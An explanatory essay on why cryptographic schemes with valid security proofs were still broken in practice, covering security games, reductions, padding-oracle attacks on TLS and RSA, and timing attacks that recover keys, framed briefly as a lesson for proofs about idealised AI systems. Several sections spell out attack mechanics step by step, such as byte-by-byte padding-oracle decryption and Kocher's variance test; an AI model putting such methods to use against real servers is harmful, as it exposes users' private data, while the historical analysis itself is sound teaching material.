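# Attacks that bypass proven cryptographic security, and what they imply for proofs about idealised AI systems

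## What does a security proof promise, and what does it leave out?

Cryptography is the design and study of methods for communicating safely when an adversary may be listening or interfering. It protects bank payments, web browsing and private messages. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have supported their designs with security proofs, which show mathematically that any attacker who could break a system, in a precisely defined sense, could also solve a problem that experts believe is too hard for any computer. Attackers have still broken many deployed systems whose proofs were correct, by exploiting things the mathematics did not describe, such as the time a computation took, the wording of an error message or a bug in the code. Researchers who prove theorems about idealised AI systems face a similar gap. Their theorems are about mathematically defined agents, such as a perfect Bayesian reasoner,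 while the AI systems in use are neural networks whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data.

### Keys, ciphers and signatures

Bellare and Rogaway's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2005) describes ideal communication as a pipe between sender and receiver that no outsider can listen to or tamper with. The internet has no such pipe, so cryptography imitates two of the pipe's properties, privacy and authenticity, using keys, which are strings of bits that the adversary does not have.

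Encryption turns a readable message (the plaintext) into a ciphertext that only someone with the right key can turn back. In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key. The usual building block is a block cipher, a function that reversibly scrambles a fixed-length block in a different way for each key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), for example, works on blocks of 128 bits. A mode of operation specifies how to apply a block cipher to longer messages. To authenticate a message, the sender can attach a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the message and the shared key, which the receiver checks.

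Public-key encryption, an idea Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, gives the receiver two keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. In a digital signature scheme, the holder of the secret key signs a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

For most of history, designers proposed a cryptographic scheme, looked for attacks, patched the scheme and looked again, never knowing when they had finished. Claude Shannon showed that a ciphertext can reveal nothing about the message, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, but this perfect secrecy requires a key as long as all the data it protects. Practical systems use one short key for a lot of data, so they can only be secure against attackers with limited computing power. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali worked out how to define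 that kind of security and prove it.

### Security as a game

Security is harder to define than it looks. An encryption scheme can keep an attacker from finding the key and still let them read the message. It can also keep them from recovering the whole message and still be insecure. Bellare and Rogaway imagine a missile command centre that sends only "fire" or "don't fire", and always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a missile take off after one transmission will recognise the order next time without decrypting anything.

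Cryptographers therefore define security through a game. Its rules make up the security model: a formal description of the system, of what the attacker can see and do, and of what counts as a break. The basic game for encryption has the name IND-CPA, for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, and it runs as follows. A random key and a hidden coin toss fix the set-up. The attacker then submits two messages of equal length to an oracle, which is the general word for anything that answers an attacker's queries. Depending on the coin, the oracle encrypts either always the left message or always the right one, and returns the ciphertext. The attacker can repeat this many times, choosing each pair in the light of earlier answers, and finally guesses the coin. A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage measures only the excess:

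advantage = 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1

An attacker's advantage is 0 if it guesses blindly and 1 if it always guesses correctly. A scheme is IND-CPA secure if no attacker with practical computing time and a practical number of queries gets a significant advantage.

The simplest mode of operation, electronic codebook (ECB), encrypts each block separately, so an attacker can win this game with a single query. The attacker submits a block of zeros followed by a block of ones as the left-hand message, and two blocks of zeros as the right-hand one. The two ciphertext blocks match exactly when the oracle encrypted the right-hand message, so the attacker's advantage is 1, however strong the block cipher. A similar attack works against any scheme that always gives the same ciphertext for the same message, which is why modern encryption mixes in fresh randomness or a running counter.

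Counter mode picks a random starting number, applies the block cipher to that number and its successors, and combines the output with the message by flipping each message bit where the output has a 1. It is IND-CPA secure if the block cipher is good. A stronger game, IND-CCA (for chosen-ciphertext attack), also gives the attacker a decryption oracle, which decrypts any ciphertext except those that came from the encryption oracle. Counter mode fails completely in this game, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. The attacker submits a message of all zeros and a message of all ones, receives the encryption of one of them, flips every bit of that ciphertext, and asks for the decryption of the altered version. If the result is all ones, the encrypted message was all zeros. This attack has an advantage of 1 and takes one query to each oracle. Even Shannon's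 perfectly secret scheme can be broken by a chosen-ciphertext attack. The IND-CPA proof for counter mode is still correct, because it covers only attackers who cannot get anything decrypted.

### How a reduction works

Nobody can test a scheme against every possible attacker, including those nobody has thought of. A security proof can instead use a reduction, a procedure that converts any attacker A that breaks the scheme into an attacker B that breaks the underlying component.

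For counter mode, B is given an oracle that is either AES under a secret key or a truly random function, and has to tell which. B plays the IND-CPA game with A, tossing the coin itself and querying its oracle wherever counter mode would call AES. If the oracle is random and no counter value repeats, each message is mixed with fresh random bits and A can only guess. So if A does noticeably better than guessing, B can conclude that its oracle is probably AES. A good attacker on counter mode would thus give a good attacker on AES, so if no good attacker on AES exists, counter mode is secure in this game.

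The argument also yields numbers. Up to small constant factors, the bound is

advantage of A ≤ advantage of B + σ²/2ⁿ

where n is the block length in bits and σ is the total number of blocks encrypted. The last term covers the chance that counter values collide. Bellare and Rogaway work through a case with AES (n = 128) and 2³⁰ messages of one kilobyte each, about a billion messages and 2³⁶ blocks in all. They suppose that the best way to tell AES from a random function is to wait for coincidences among its outputs, which gives B an advantage of at most σ²/2¹²⁸. The attacker's advantage then comes to about 2⁻⁵⁵, or one in 36 quadrillion. After 2⁶⁴ blocks the bound is no longer below 1, and it gives no assurance at all.

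Engineers use bounds like this one to set usage limits. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026), a draft guide from the internet's Crypto Forum Research Group, covers algorithms that encrypt and authenticate in one operation. One of these is the widely used AES-GCM, which combines counter mode with an authentication tag. The draft bounds an attacker's advantage against its confidentiality by (s + q + 1)²/2¹²⁹ for q messages with s blocks in total. To keep this advantage below 2⁻⁵⁰, an application can encrypt at most roughly six billion messages of about 1,500 bytes under a single key. A system with many keys needs a different calculation, because an attacker may need to break only one of them.

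Reductions also differ in how strong a guarantee they give. In *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, Damgård describes reductions that turn an attack of T steps into a solution to the hard problem in f(T) steps. If f(T) is about T, an attack takes about as many steps as solving the problem. If f(T) is T², a problem that takes 2⁸⁰ steps to solve guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, which is within reach of an ordinary computer. Damgård values even a loose reduction like this one, because it shows that the design has no efficient shortcut around the hard problem, which is the form design errors usually take.

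### Four components and a fifth step

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, two mathematicians on the sceptical side of a long dispute over what such proofs are worth, break the method into four components:

1. a description of the protocol, meaning every step that each party carries out, including how it generates keys and checks what it receives;
2. definitions of the attacker's goal, computing power and ways of interacting with the protocol;
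3. assumptions, for instance that factoring large numbers is hard;
4. the proof itself, which shows that an attacker who reaches the goal would make one of the assumptions false.

Ideally there is a fifth step, in which somebody interprets the theorem for practitioners and gives them exactly the assurance that it supports.

Each of these can go wrong. A protocol description may assume that incoming values have the right form. If the software never checks, an attacker can send a malformed value and may be able to work out a secret key from the reply. Definitions may give the attacker fewer powers than real attackers have. The evidence for an assumption may be thin, and a proof may contain a gap. The interpretation fails when a conditional result reaches its users without the conditions, and the vocabulary makes this more likely. Koblitz and Menezes worry that an engineer who reads "provably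 secure" will think of the theorems of school geometry. Bellare and Rogaway, who teach the method, also find the phrase misleading in some ways. They sometimes prefer "reductionist security", and they point out that choosing a model and a definition, which is probably the central step, involves no proving.

### From the theorem to the running system

Bellare and Rogaway openly limit their subject by assuming that users keep their secret keys safe and that the rest of the system "is competent at doing its job". This limit is reasonable, since no single theorem could cover a whole computer. Their diagram of the method runs from problem through definition, protocol, reduction and implementation to "DONE".

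*SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography by Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, separates the levels of design, implementation and deployment. Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptographic software, also treats the published standard as a separate level, where the concern is whether the text is ambiguous. A finer division has six layers.

| Layer | What it adds | What can go wrong there |
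|---|---|---|
| Protocol on paper | The description and security model that the theorem covers | The model omits a step, or an ability that real attackers have |
| Published standard | Message formats, error handling, optional features, support for older versions | Ambiguous wording; details absent from the proof; weak options that an attacker can force on both parties |
| Source code | Data structures, memory handling, input checks | Implementation flaw: a difference between what the specification requires and what the code does |
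| Compiled program | The machine instructions that the compiler chooses | The compiler removes or rewrites code that protected a secret |
| Processor | Running time, power use, memory caches, hardware faults | Side channel: information escapes through how a computation runs and not through its intended output |
| Calling application | Choice of keys and settings, reactions to errors | Misuse: use of a sound component outside the conditions under which it is secure |

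In *Verifiable side-channel security of cryptographic implementations*, Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues attribute much of the trouble in the middle rows to two causes. First, proofs work with short algorithmic descriptions, so programmers, who may not be specialists, have to fill in the missing details. Second, proofs usually treat the system as a black box, assuming that the attacker sees inputs and outputs but not the physical traces of the computation.

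AES-GCM is a simple example of the bottom row. Every message needs a nonce, a number that the application must never use twice with the same key. The six-billion figure above holds only if nonces never repeat. Günther and colleagues warn that a repeated nonce has serious consequences for confidentiality and integrity. If an application resets its nonce counter after a crash but keeps the old key, the theorem no longer covers it, even if every line of its encryption code is correct.

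### Three ways a proven system can fail

A scheme can also fail for reasons unrelated to these layers, such as a false hardness assumption. Koblitz and Menezes collect examples, many involving new problems that few people had studied. One encryption scheme relied on the difficulty of solving certain systems of quadratic equations. Its designers claimed at least 80 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take about 2⁸⁰ steps or more. Martin Albrecht and colleagues recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one proposed set of parameters and in 30 minutes for another.

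A proof may also be wrong. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published a proof for OAEP, a method of preparing messages for public-key encryption, and nobody noticed an error in it for seven years. OCB2, a scheme for authenticated encryption, also had a flawed proof. It was published in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009, and practical attacks followed in 2018. Koblitz and Menezes list ten flawed proofs for protocols of practical importance, seven of them from the field's two leading conferences, Crypto and Eurocrypt. They blame haste and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers need not read. A flawed proof does not always mean a broken system. An error in the 2004 proof for GCM was found in 2012, but the mode is still widely used, with limits based on later proofs. Machine checking can catch such errors.

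It cannot by itself detect when a valid proof models the wrong thing. Barbosa and colleagues call this inappropriate modelling, distinguish it from erroneous arguments, and describe it as a common pitfall. One example is cipher block chaining (CBC), a mode that combines each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. Bellare and Rogaway prove that CBC with a random starting value is IND-CPA secure in a game where the attacker submits a whole message before seeing any of its ciphertext. Antoine Joux, Gwenaëlle Martinet and Frédéric Valette noticed that a smart card may return each encrypted block as soon as it is ready. An attacker who sees that block can choose the next message block to cancel it out, and so control the input to the block cipher. Equal inputs give equal outputs, so the attacker can recognise repeated inputs, as in ECB.

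The theorem about CBC is still true, but it does not describe the card. This difference between what a theorem describes and what people deploy is an abstraction gap. Rechecking the proof will not reveal it. Finding it requires comparing the model with the machine, including details that look too small to matter. In the textbook definition of symmetric encryption, for example, a failed decryption produces only a symbol meaning "invalid". When decryption fails on a real server, the server has to send something back, and it takes some time to do so.

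## How did error messages about padding break encryption that had been proved secure?

The longest-running problem with failed decryptions has affected TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects most web traffic, and its predecessor SSL. Cryptographers published a security proof for TLS's CBC encryption in 2001 and a more realistic one in 2011. Within two years of each proof, someone recovered encrypted data from TLS software without finding any error in the mathematics. Both attacks used an oracle that revealed whether the padding, the filler at the end of a message, was well formed.

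### MAC, then pad, then encrypt

The formula for CBC encryption is:

Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

Here E is the block cipher under the secret key, and P and C are plaintext and ciphertext blocks. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or (XOR), which flips each bit of one value where the other has a 1. The first message block has no predecessor, so the sender supplies a starting value, C₀. To decrypt, the receiver runs the block cipher backwards (D) and XORs again: Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁. An attacker who flips a bit in one ciphertext block therefore flips the bit in the same position in the next plaintext block.

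CBC only works on whole blocks, so the sender fills the last one with padding. TLS always adds at least one byte, and each padding byte has a value one less than the number of bytes added. Valid padding, in hexadecimal, is 00, or 01 01, or 02 02 02, and so on.

A TLS sender using CBC computes a MAC over the message, appends the tag, pads the result and encrypts everything. The receiver reverses these steps, so it must examine and remove the padding before checking the MAC. The MAC does not cover the padding, and the receiver processes the padding before establishing whether the message is genuine.

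### Krawczyk's theorem

In *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, Krawczyk (2001) compared three ways of combining a cipher with a MAC. SSL authenticated the message and then encrypted, IPsec (which protects traffic at the network level) encrypted the message and then authenticated the ciphertext, and the remote-login protocol SSH encrypted and authenticated the message separately. Only the IPsec order is secure with every IND-CPA-secure cipher and every secure MAC.

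Krawczyk built a cipher to show that SSL's order, authenticating and then encrypting, can fail. The cipher encodes each 0 bit as 00 and each 1 bit as either 01 or 10, then XORs the result with a random pad. It has perfect secrecy on its own, but an attacker can flip the two ciphertext bits that correspond to one encoded pair and watch how the receiver reacts. If the encoded pair was 01 or 10, it still stands for 1, and the receiver accepts the message. If it was 00, it becomes 11, which is invalid, and the receiver rejects the message. The reaction reveals one bit of the message, and the attacker can recover a password by repeating the attack for each bit.

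Krawczyk then proved that SSL's order is safe with CBC. If the block cipher and the MAC are secure, an attacker who sees any practical amount of traffic has only a tiny chance of producing a new ciphertext that the receiver will accept. Krawczyk concluded in the abstract that existing implementations using this mode "are safe".

The theorem assumes that messages fill a whole number of blocks and the MAC tag fills exactly one, so there is no padding. It also assumes that the sender picks a fresh random starting value for every message. TLS 1.0, the version then in use, added padding and reused the last ciphertext block of one message as the starting value of the next. Krawczyk called the result fragile and warned that innocuous-looking changes to the encryption, such as an encoding step before it, could be fatal, and padding is such a step.

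### Vaudenay's attack on one byte

A year later, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed how to decrypt CBC ciphertexts using only a padding oracle. Suppose an attacker has recorded a ciphertext block whose plaintext ends in the letter k, stored as 6b, and the preceding ciphertext block ends in 3a. Running the block cipher backwards on the recorded block gives a value ending in 51, because 51 ⊕ 3a = 6b. The attacker can see the 3a, but not the 51 or the 6b.

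The attacker now sends the server a forged ciphertext, made of a block the attacker chose followed by the recorded block. If the last byte of the chosen block is r, the decrypted message will end in 51 ⊕ r. The attacker tries each value of r in turn.

| r | Last decrypted byte (51 ⊕ r) | What the server finds |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 51 | Invalid padding |
| 01 | 50 | Invalid padding |
| … | … | … |
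| 51 | 00 | Valid padding, then a wrong MAC |

When the answer changes from a padding error to a MAC error, the attacker knows that the last byte decrypted to 00, so the hidden value is 51. XORing this with the visible 3a gives 6b, the letter k. Occasionally the padding is valid for another reason, such as the message ending in 01 01. The attacker can rule this out by changing the second-to-last byte and trying again.

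To find the next byte, the attacker sets r to 50, so that the last byte decrypts to 01, and varies the byte before r until the last two bytes decrypt to 01 01, which is valid padding. The attacker recovers the rest of the block in the same way.

Each byte takes at most 256 queries, and about half that on average, so a 16-byte AES block takes at most 4,096 queries. A brute-force search for a 128-bit key would take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The attacker never learns the key, and a stronger block cipher would not prevent the attack.

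Vaudenay also tested this approach on HCBC, a mode that Mihir Bellare and colleagues had designed and proved secure against chosen-plaintext attacks. HCBC puts each ciphertext block through a second keyed function before mixing it with the next message block. For one natural choice of function, a padding oracle lets an attacker recover that function's key, which is a worse failure than in plain CBC. Vaudenay saw no contradiction with the theorem, because the security model did not give the attacker a padding oracle.

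The attack was barely practical against TLS at first. A padding error ended the session and destroyed its keys, so an attacker had only one guess at the last byte, with a 1 in 256 chance of success. TLS also encrypted its error messages, which hid the type of error from an eavesdropper. WTLS, a variant for mobile phones, was easier to attack because it sent its padding errors unencrypted and usually kept the session open.

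### Timing the error

In 2003, Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues got around both obstacles in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*. They could not read the encrypted error message, so they measured how long it took to arrive. Popular TLS software computed the MAC only if the padding was good. Computing the MAC takes longer for longer messages, so the researchers put as much random data as TLS allowed in front of their forgeries. On a local network, padding errors then came back after 21.57 milliseconds on average and MAC errors after 23.63. Single measurements varied by almost as much as this difference, but a few repetitions were enough to tell the two errors apart.

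Because the attack broke sessions, Canvel and colleagues looked for a secret that a program sends repeatedly in the same position. Microsoft's Outlook Express checked for new mail every five minutes by default, logged in separately for each folder, and carried on after the protocol errors that the attack caused. They calculated that an attacker would have an even chance of recovering an eight-letter password that appears in a dictionary after 166 sessions, and eight random bytes after 4,239. With five folders and a check every minute, 166 sessions take about half an hour.

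Krawczyk's proof had excluded the part of the protocol that was attacked. Koblitz and Menezes quote Jean Paul Degabriele, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson, who later judged the proof mathematically correct but not directly applicable to the protocol as specified.

TLS 1.1, published in 2006, required implementations to send the same error for bad padding and for a bad MAC, and to take essentially the same time to process both. When the padding was invalid, the software was to treat the message as if it had no padding and check the MAC anyway. The standard acknowledged that this "leaves a small timing channel", because the MAC would then cover slightly more data, but stated that the channel was not believed to be exploitable.

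### BEAST and the predictable starting value

TLS 1.1 also required a new starting value for each message. Phillip Rogaway and Wei Dai had already noticed a weakness in the chained starting values of TLS 1.0, and in 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo turned it into a working attack, BEAST (Browser Exploit Against SSL/TLS).

An eavesdropper on TLS 1.0 can see the next starting value, V, before the sender encrypts the next message. To test whether an earlier block P, encrypted as E(P ⊕ C′), equals a guess G, the attacker must get the victim's browser to encrypt the block G ⊕ C′ ⊕ V next. CBC XORs this block with V, the two Vs cancel, and the output is E(G ⊕ C′). If this matches the earlier ciphertext block, the guess was right. The smart-card attack on CBC relies on a similar cancellation.

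Guessing a whole block at once is infeasible, so Duong and Rizzo adjusted the length of the browser's requests so that each target block contained only one unknown byte of a login cookie, which leaves at most 256 guesses. The attacker must control some of what the browser encrypts, for example through malicious JavaScript on a web page. TLS 1.1 had removed the weakness five years earlier, but much of the web still used TLS 1.0.

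### A proof that includes the padding

*Tag Size Does Matter*, by Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, appeared in the same year as BEAST and analysed CBC encryption with padding, as TLS 1.1 and 1.2 specify it. It also set a stricter security goal that included hiding the length of messages. TLS lets a sender add up to 256 bytes of padding to disguise a message's length, since eavesdroppers had inferred which web pages people visited, and even parts of internet phone calls, from the lengths of encrypted messages. The usual definitions of security do not cover length hiding, because they require the attacker to choose two messages of equal length.

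In their game for length-hiding authenticated encryption, the attacker can submit two messages of different lengths, along with a length for the ciphertext, and has to work out which one the oracle encrypted. The attacker can also submit forged ciphertexts.

Paterson and colleagues proved that TLS meets this definition under certain conditions, one of which is that the MAC tag is long enough. If the tag is so short that the message, tag and one byte of padding fit into a single block, an attacker who can alter traffic can tell an encrypted "YES" from an encrypted "NO" when the sender has used extra padding. The standard tags in TLS were long enough to prevent this, but a standardised extension allowed shorter tags that were not.

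Another condition is that the receiver must not reveal, through its error messages or timing, why a decryption failed. The paper warns that its results may not hold without this condition.

### Lucky Thirteen

Two years later, AlFardan and Paterson showed in *Lucky Thirteen* that TLS software did not meet this condition even when it followed the standard's advice. Paterson had co-written the 2011 proof.

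The attack depends on how TLS computes its MACs. TLS uses HMAC, which processes data in 64-byte chunks and runs a routine called a compression function on each. Including fixed overheads, HMAC runs this function four times for up to 55 bytes of data and five times for 56 to 119 bytes. TLS puts 13 bytes of header information in front of the message before computing the MAC, and the attack is named after these 13 bytes.

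The attacker sends a ciphertext that decrypts to exactly 64 bytes, with the target block at the end. With a 20-byte tag, there are three possibilities:

| End of the decrypted data | Padding removed | Data under the MAC | Compression runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid padding | None | 64 − 20 + 13 = 57 bytes | 5 |
| 00 | 1 byte | 56 bytes | 5 |
| 01 01, or longer valid padding | 2 bytes or more | At most 55 bytes | 4 |

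The MAC check fails in every case, and the server sends the same error. But when the data ends in 01 01, the server does one fewer compression run, so the error comes slightly sooner. The difference is about 500 to 1,000 processor cycles, or less than a microsecond on a modern machine.

An attacker who can detect this has a padding oracle again, but must now get two bytes right at once. There are up to 65,536 combinations to try, and each must be repeated many times to average out random network delays. With 128 repetitions, the attack takes up to about 8.4 million sessions. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that this would take around 64 hours in their laboratory, and did not run it. They did run a version in which the attacker already knows one of the last two bytes. It recovered the other byte in 93% of trials with 32,768 sessions, and in all trials with 65,536. The attacker was on the same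 local network as the server, and they expected the attack on TLS to fail or need far more sessions if the attacker were further away.

For login cookies, the number of sessions needed falls to about 8,192 per byte if malicious code in the browser opens the sessions and the attacker uses BEAST's method of placing one unknown byte at a time. DTLS, a version of TLS for uses like voice calls and games, was more vulnerable because it does not end the session after an error. The attacker could also send ten copies of a forgery in quick succession to add up the time differences. In the experiments, this recovered two unknown bytes 93% of the time with about 524,000 trials in a single session.

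AlFardan and Paterson did not consider the attack on TLS a significant danger to ordinary users, because it required a determined attacker close to the target. The attack was more damaging as evidence about the proof, since all seven open-source implementations they examined, by testing them or reading the code, were potentially vulnerable. Another group had independently noticed much the same timing difference but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

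The 2011 theorem remained true, and it remained more useful than Krawczyk's because the 2011 paper stated the exact property on which security depended. Krawczyk's 2001 model had left out padding altogether. Engineers who read the 2011 paper knew what their code had to achieve, but they had no reliable way to check that it did.

### Proving that the code gives nothing away

Amazon's TLS library s2n, released in June 2015, shows how hard that checking is. It had only about 6,000 lines of code, and its developers said it had gone through three outside security evaluations as well as penetration tests. Martin Albrecht and Kenneth Paterson still found a timing leak that attackers could exploit with the methods of Lucky Thirteen. After Amazon fixed it, Almeida and colleagues found another leak inside the countermeasure. The code carried out a dummy compression run for certain padding lengths to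 even out the running time, but an off-by-one error in a comparison made it also do this for four lengths that did not need it. A separate defence, a random delay before reporting any error, protected complete installations of s2n, but not programs that used the encryption component alone.

The fix for Lucky Thirteen in OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, left out a length check. This created a new padding oracle on processors with built-in AES instructions, and the project corrected the error in May 2016.

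Almeida and colleagues concluded that testing and code review were not good enough for this job, and built a version of TLS's CBC encryption with machine-checked proofs at three levels:

1. A mathematical description of the scheme is secure against an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs.
2. The program, written in C and compiled to machine instructions, computes exactly what the description says.
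3. The sequence of instructions that it executes and of memory addresses that it uses does not depend on secrets, the core of what programmers call constant-time code.

Together, these imply that the compiled program remains secure against an attacker who can watch that sequence. Uniform error reporting now follows from the third proof, whereas in 2011 the reader had to take it on trust. The researchers still relied on some published security proofs for the scheme that they did not redo by machine. They also assumed that an attacker observes only instructions and addresses, and left practitioners to judge whether that holds for real attackers.

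### Checking before decrypting

A simpler remedy is to reject forged messages before decrypting them. In authenticated encryption modes such as AES-GCM, the sender computes the tag from the ciphertext, and the receiver checks it before using any decrypted data. Encrypting and then computing a MAC over the ciphertext has the same effect. Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk had already proved that order secure in 2001.

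Vaudenay's attack would fail against such a system because every forgery would fail the tag check in the same way, whatever its padding. AES-GCM also has no padding, since it uses counter mode. Programmers still have to compare tags in constant time and never repeat a nonce, but the server no longer reacts to the contents of a secret message that an attacker has altered.

Paterson and colleagues had recommended this change in 2011, and AlFardan and Paterson repeated the advice in 2013. Adoption was slow. TLS 1.2 was the first version to support authenticated encryption modes, and a survey in January 2013 found that only 11.4% of 200,000 websites supported TLS 1.2. In 2014 another attack, POODLE, exploited the even looser padding format of SSL 3.0. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped CBC. In 2019 Robert Merget, Juraj Somorovsky and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites and still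 found CBC padding oracles on 1.83% of them. Some showed only in small details, such as the order of the error messages.

### The same flaw in RSA

This remedy needs a key that sender and receiver already share. In public-key encryption, anyone can create a valid ciphertext, so the receiver has to decrypt first and check afterwards.

RSA, a public-key scheme, encrypts a message m, treated as a large number, as the ciphertext c = mᵉ mod n. The numbers e and n are public, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. An older standard, PKCS #1 v1.5, pads the message before encryption so that it starts with the bytes 00 02, followed by random non-zero bytes, a 00 and the real content. SSL used this format to send the secret from which both sides derived their session keys.

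In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt such a message with an oracle that reveals only whether the format is correct. If an attacker multiplies c by sᵉ for some number s, the result decrypts to m × s mod n. When the server accepts the format, the attacker learns that this product starts with 00 02 and so lies in a narrow range, which limits what m can be. After about a million queries for a 1,024-bit key, only one value of m remains possible. An attacker can record a session and decrypt it later, as long as the server still uses the same key.

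PKCS #1 v1.5 had no proof of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. Its successor used OAEP, which had one, though the original proof contained the error described earlier and cryptographers had to repair it for RSA. In 2001 James Manger attacked OAEP's decoding procedure. The receiver first checks that the decrypted number is below a fixed threshold, so that its leading byte is 00, and then checks the rest of the format. Koblitz and Menezes explain that the error message, or the time before the failure, could reveal which check had failed. An attacker with this information learns whether m × s mod n is below the threshold, and can roughly halve the range of possible messages with each query. For a 1,024-bit key, about 1,100 queries are enough. The proof did not cover this attack because the decryption oracle in its model returns the same "invalid" symbol for every failure.

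TLS kept the older format up to version 1.2 and tried to hide the failures. If the format was wrong, the server was supposed to substitute a random secret and continue, so that the connection would fail later in the same way whether or not the format had been right. Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young tested this defence in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (2018) and found vulnerable servers at 27 of the 100 most popular web domains, including those of Facebook and PayPal. Some servers revealed the failure through a different error code, others through a timeout or a dropped connection. To demonstrate the attack, the researchers signed a message with the private key of Facebook's website, since an RSA decryption oracle can also produce signatures.

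In *Everlasting ROBOT: the Marvin Attack* (2023), Hubert Kario of the software company Red Hat tested for the same flaw using only running times. Using more careful statistics than earlier tests, Kario found exploitable timing differences in several cryptographic libraries, including some whose developers believed they had fixed the flaw years before. Part of the leak came from the arithmetic on large numbers, which runs before any code checks the padding. Kario advised developers to stop using PKCS #1 v1.5 for encryption, as TLS 1.3 already had.

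## How does running time reveal a secret key?

Most padding attacks recover messages but not the key. Running time can also reveal the key, and therefore everything the key protects.

*Provable Security* (Guanciale, 2023) introduces the idea with a program that checks a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so an attacker who learns only "right" or "wrong" needs about 5,000 tries on average. But the program takes slightly longer to reject a PIN with the correct first digit, because it goes on to check the second. The attacker can try all ten values for the first digit, keep the slowest, then do the same for the other digits. This takes at most 4 × 10 = 40 tries, if the timing differences are clear enough to measure. Vaudenay's attack also saved work by testing one byte at a time.

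### Kocher's attack on exponentiation

RSA decryption and Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a shared key, both calculate yˣ mod n, where the exponent x is secret. Because x is very large, software uses a shortcut called square-and-multiply, which goes through the binary digits of x from left to right. At each bit, it multiplies the running result by y if the bit is 1 and skips this step if it is 0. It then squares the result, except after the last bit. For x = 13, or 1101 in binary, the calculation goes as follows.

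| Bit of x | Multiply by y? | Result | After squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | y | y² |
| 1 | Yes | y³ | y⁶ |
| 0 | No | y⁶ | y¹² |
| 1 | Yes | y¹³ | (finished) |

The total time roughly reveals how many of the key's bits are 1. Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed how to find out which ones. The attack works because some pairs of numbers take longer to multiply than others.

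Suppose the attacker has recorded the total time for each of many inputs y and already knows the first few bits of x. The attacker can repeat the victim's calculation up to the next bit and work out how long the multiplication at that point would take for each y. If the inputs for which it would be slow also have longer total times, the multiplication took place and the bit is 1; otherwise, the bit is 0. The attacker then uses the same recordings to find the following bit. After a wrong guess, the predicted times soon stop matching the recordings, because the attacker is predicting times for numbers that the victim never multiplied.

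Kocher turned this into a simple statistical test. The total time is

T = e + t₁ + t₂ + … + t_w

where tᵢ is the time spent on bit i of a w-bit exponent, and e covers everything else, including measurement error. If the attacker guesses a bit correctly and subtracts its predicted time from every recording, one source of variation disappears and the variance of the remaining times falls. Subtracting the prediction for a wrong guess adds unrelated variation, so the variance rises. The attacker keeps the guess with the lowest variance.

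Kocher tested this on a 120 MHz Pentium, where an exponentiation took about 420 milliseconds and varied by only about a quarter of a millisecond. With 250 timings, the test ranked the correct guess above a wrong one in 88.5% of 2,450 comparisons. Each comparison covered a single step, and a full attack would need over a hundred steps in a row, with corrections along the way.

Random delays give little protection. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, while the real difference stays the same, so 100 times more noise requires 10,000 times as many measurements. In Kocher's example, 1,000 timings break a system whose times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises the number of timings needed to about 10 million. That is more than most attackers could collect, but far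 below the security margins cryptographers usually demand.

Kocher recommended blinding instead. Before decrypting an RSA ciphertext c, the server picks a random number r and multiplies c by rᵉ, where e is now the public exponent. Decryption gives r times the message, and the server divides by r. The attacker no longer knows which number the server is raising to the secret power, so cannot predict the times. Kocher noted that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks, since a maliciously designed routine could still produce times that depend on the key alone.

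### A private key recovered over a network

In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), Brumley and Boneh used a timing attack to recover the private key of a web server running OpenSSL 0.9.7. For several years, researchers had thought such attacks mainly threatened simple devices such as smart cards. A web server runs many processes at once, which should have hidden small differences in running time, and its RSA software used optimisations that defeated Kocher's original method.

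An RSA modulus n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who learns either prime can compute the private key. To save time, OpenSSL calculated separately modulo p and modulo q. Its multiplication method sometimes needed an extra subtraction, which became more likely as the input g approached q from below, then suddenly became rare once g passed q. OpenSSL also switched between two multiplication routines near q, which had the opposite effect on the decryption time. The two effects dominated at different stages of the attack, but in both cases the time changed abruptly at q.

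This let an attacker find q by binary search. Suppose the attacker knows the first few bits of q. They compare the decryption times for two numbers. The first is made of those bits followed by zeros, and the second is identical except that its next bit is 1. If the next bit of q is also 1, neither number exceeds q and the times are similar. If the next bit of q is 0, q lies between the two numbers and the times differ. Once the attacker has half the bits of q, a known algorithm finds the rest.

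For each of 256 bits, Brumley and Boneh timed 400 neighbouring values for each of the two numbers, seven times per value. The attack took 1,433,600 queries and about two hours for a 1,024-bit key. It also worked against a server in another building about half a mile away, through three routers. TLS's defence against Bleichenbacher's attack did not help, because the leak came from the decryption itself.

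The researchers had factored a 1,024-bit number, which nobody could then do from the public key alone. This did not contradict RSA's hardness assumption, which covers attackers who have only the public key. The researchers could also time a server that took longer to decrypt numbers on one side of q than on the other.

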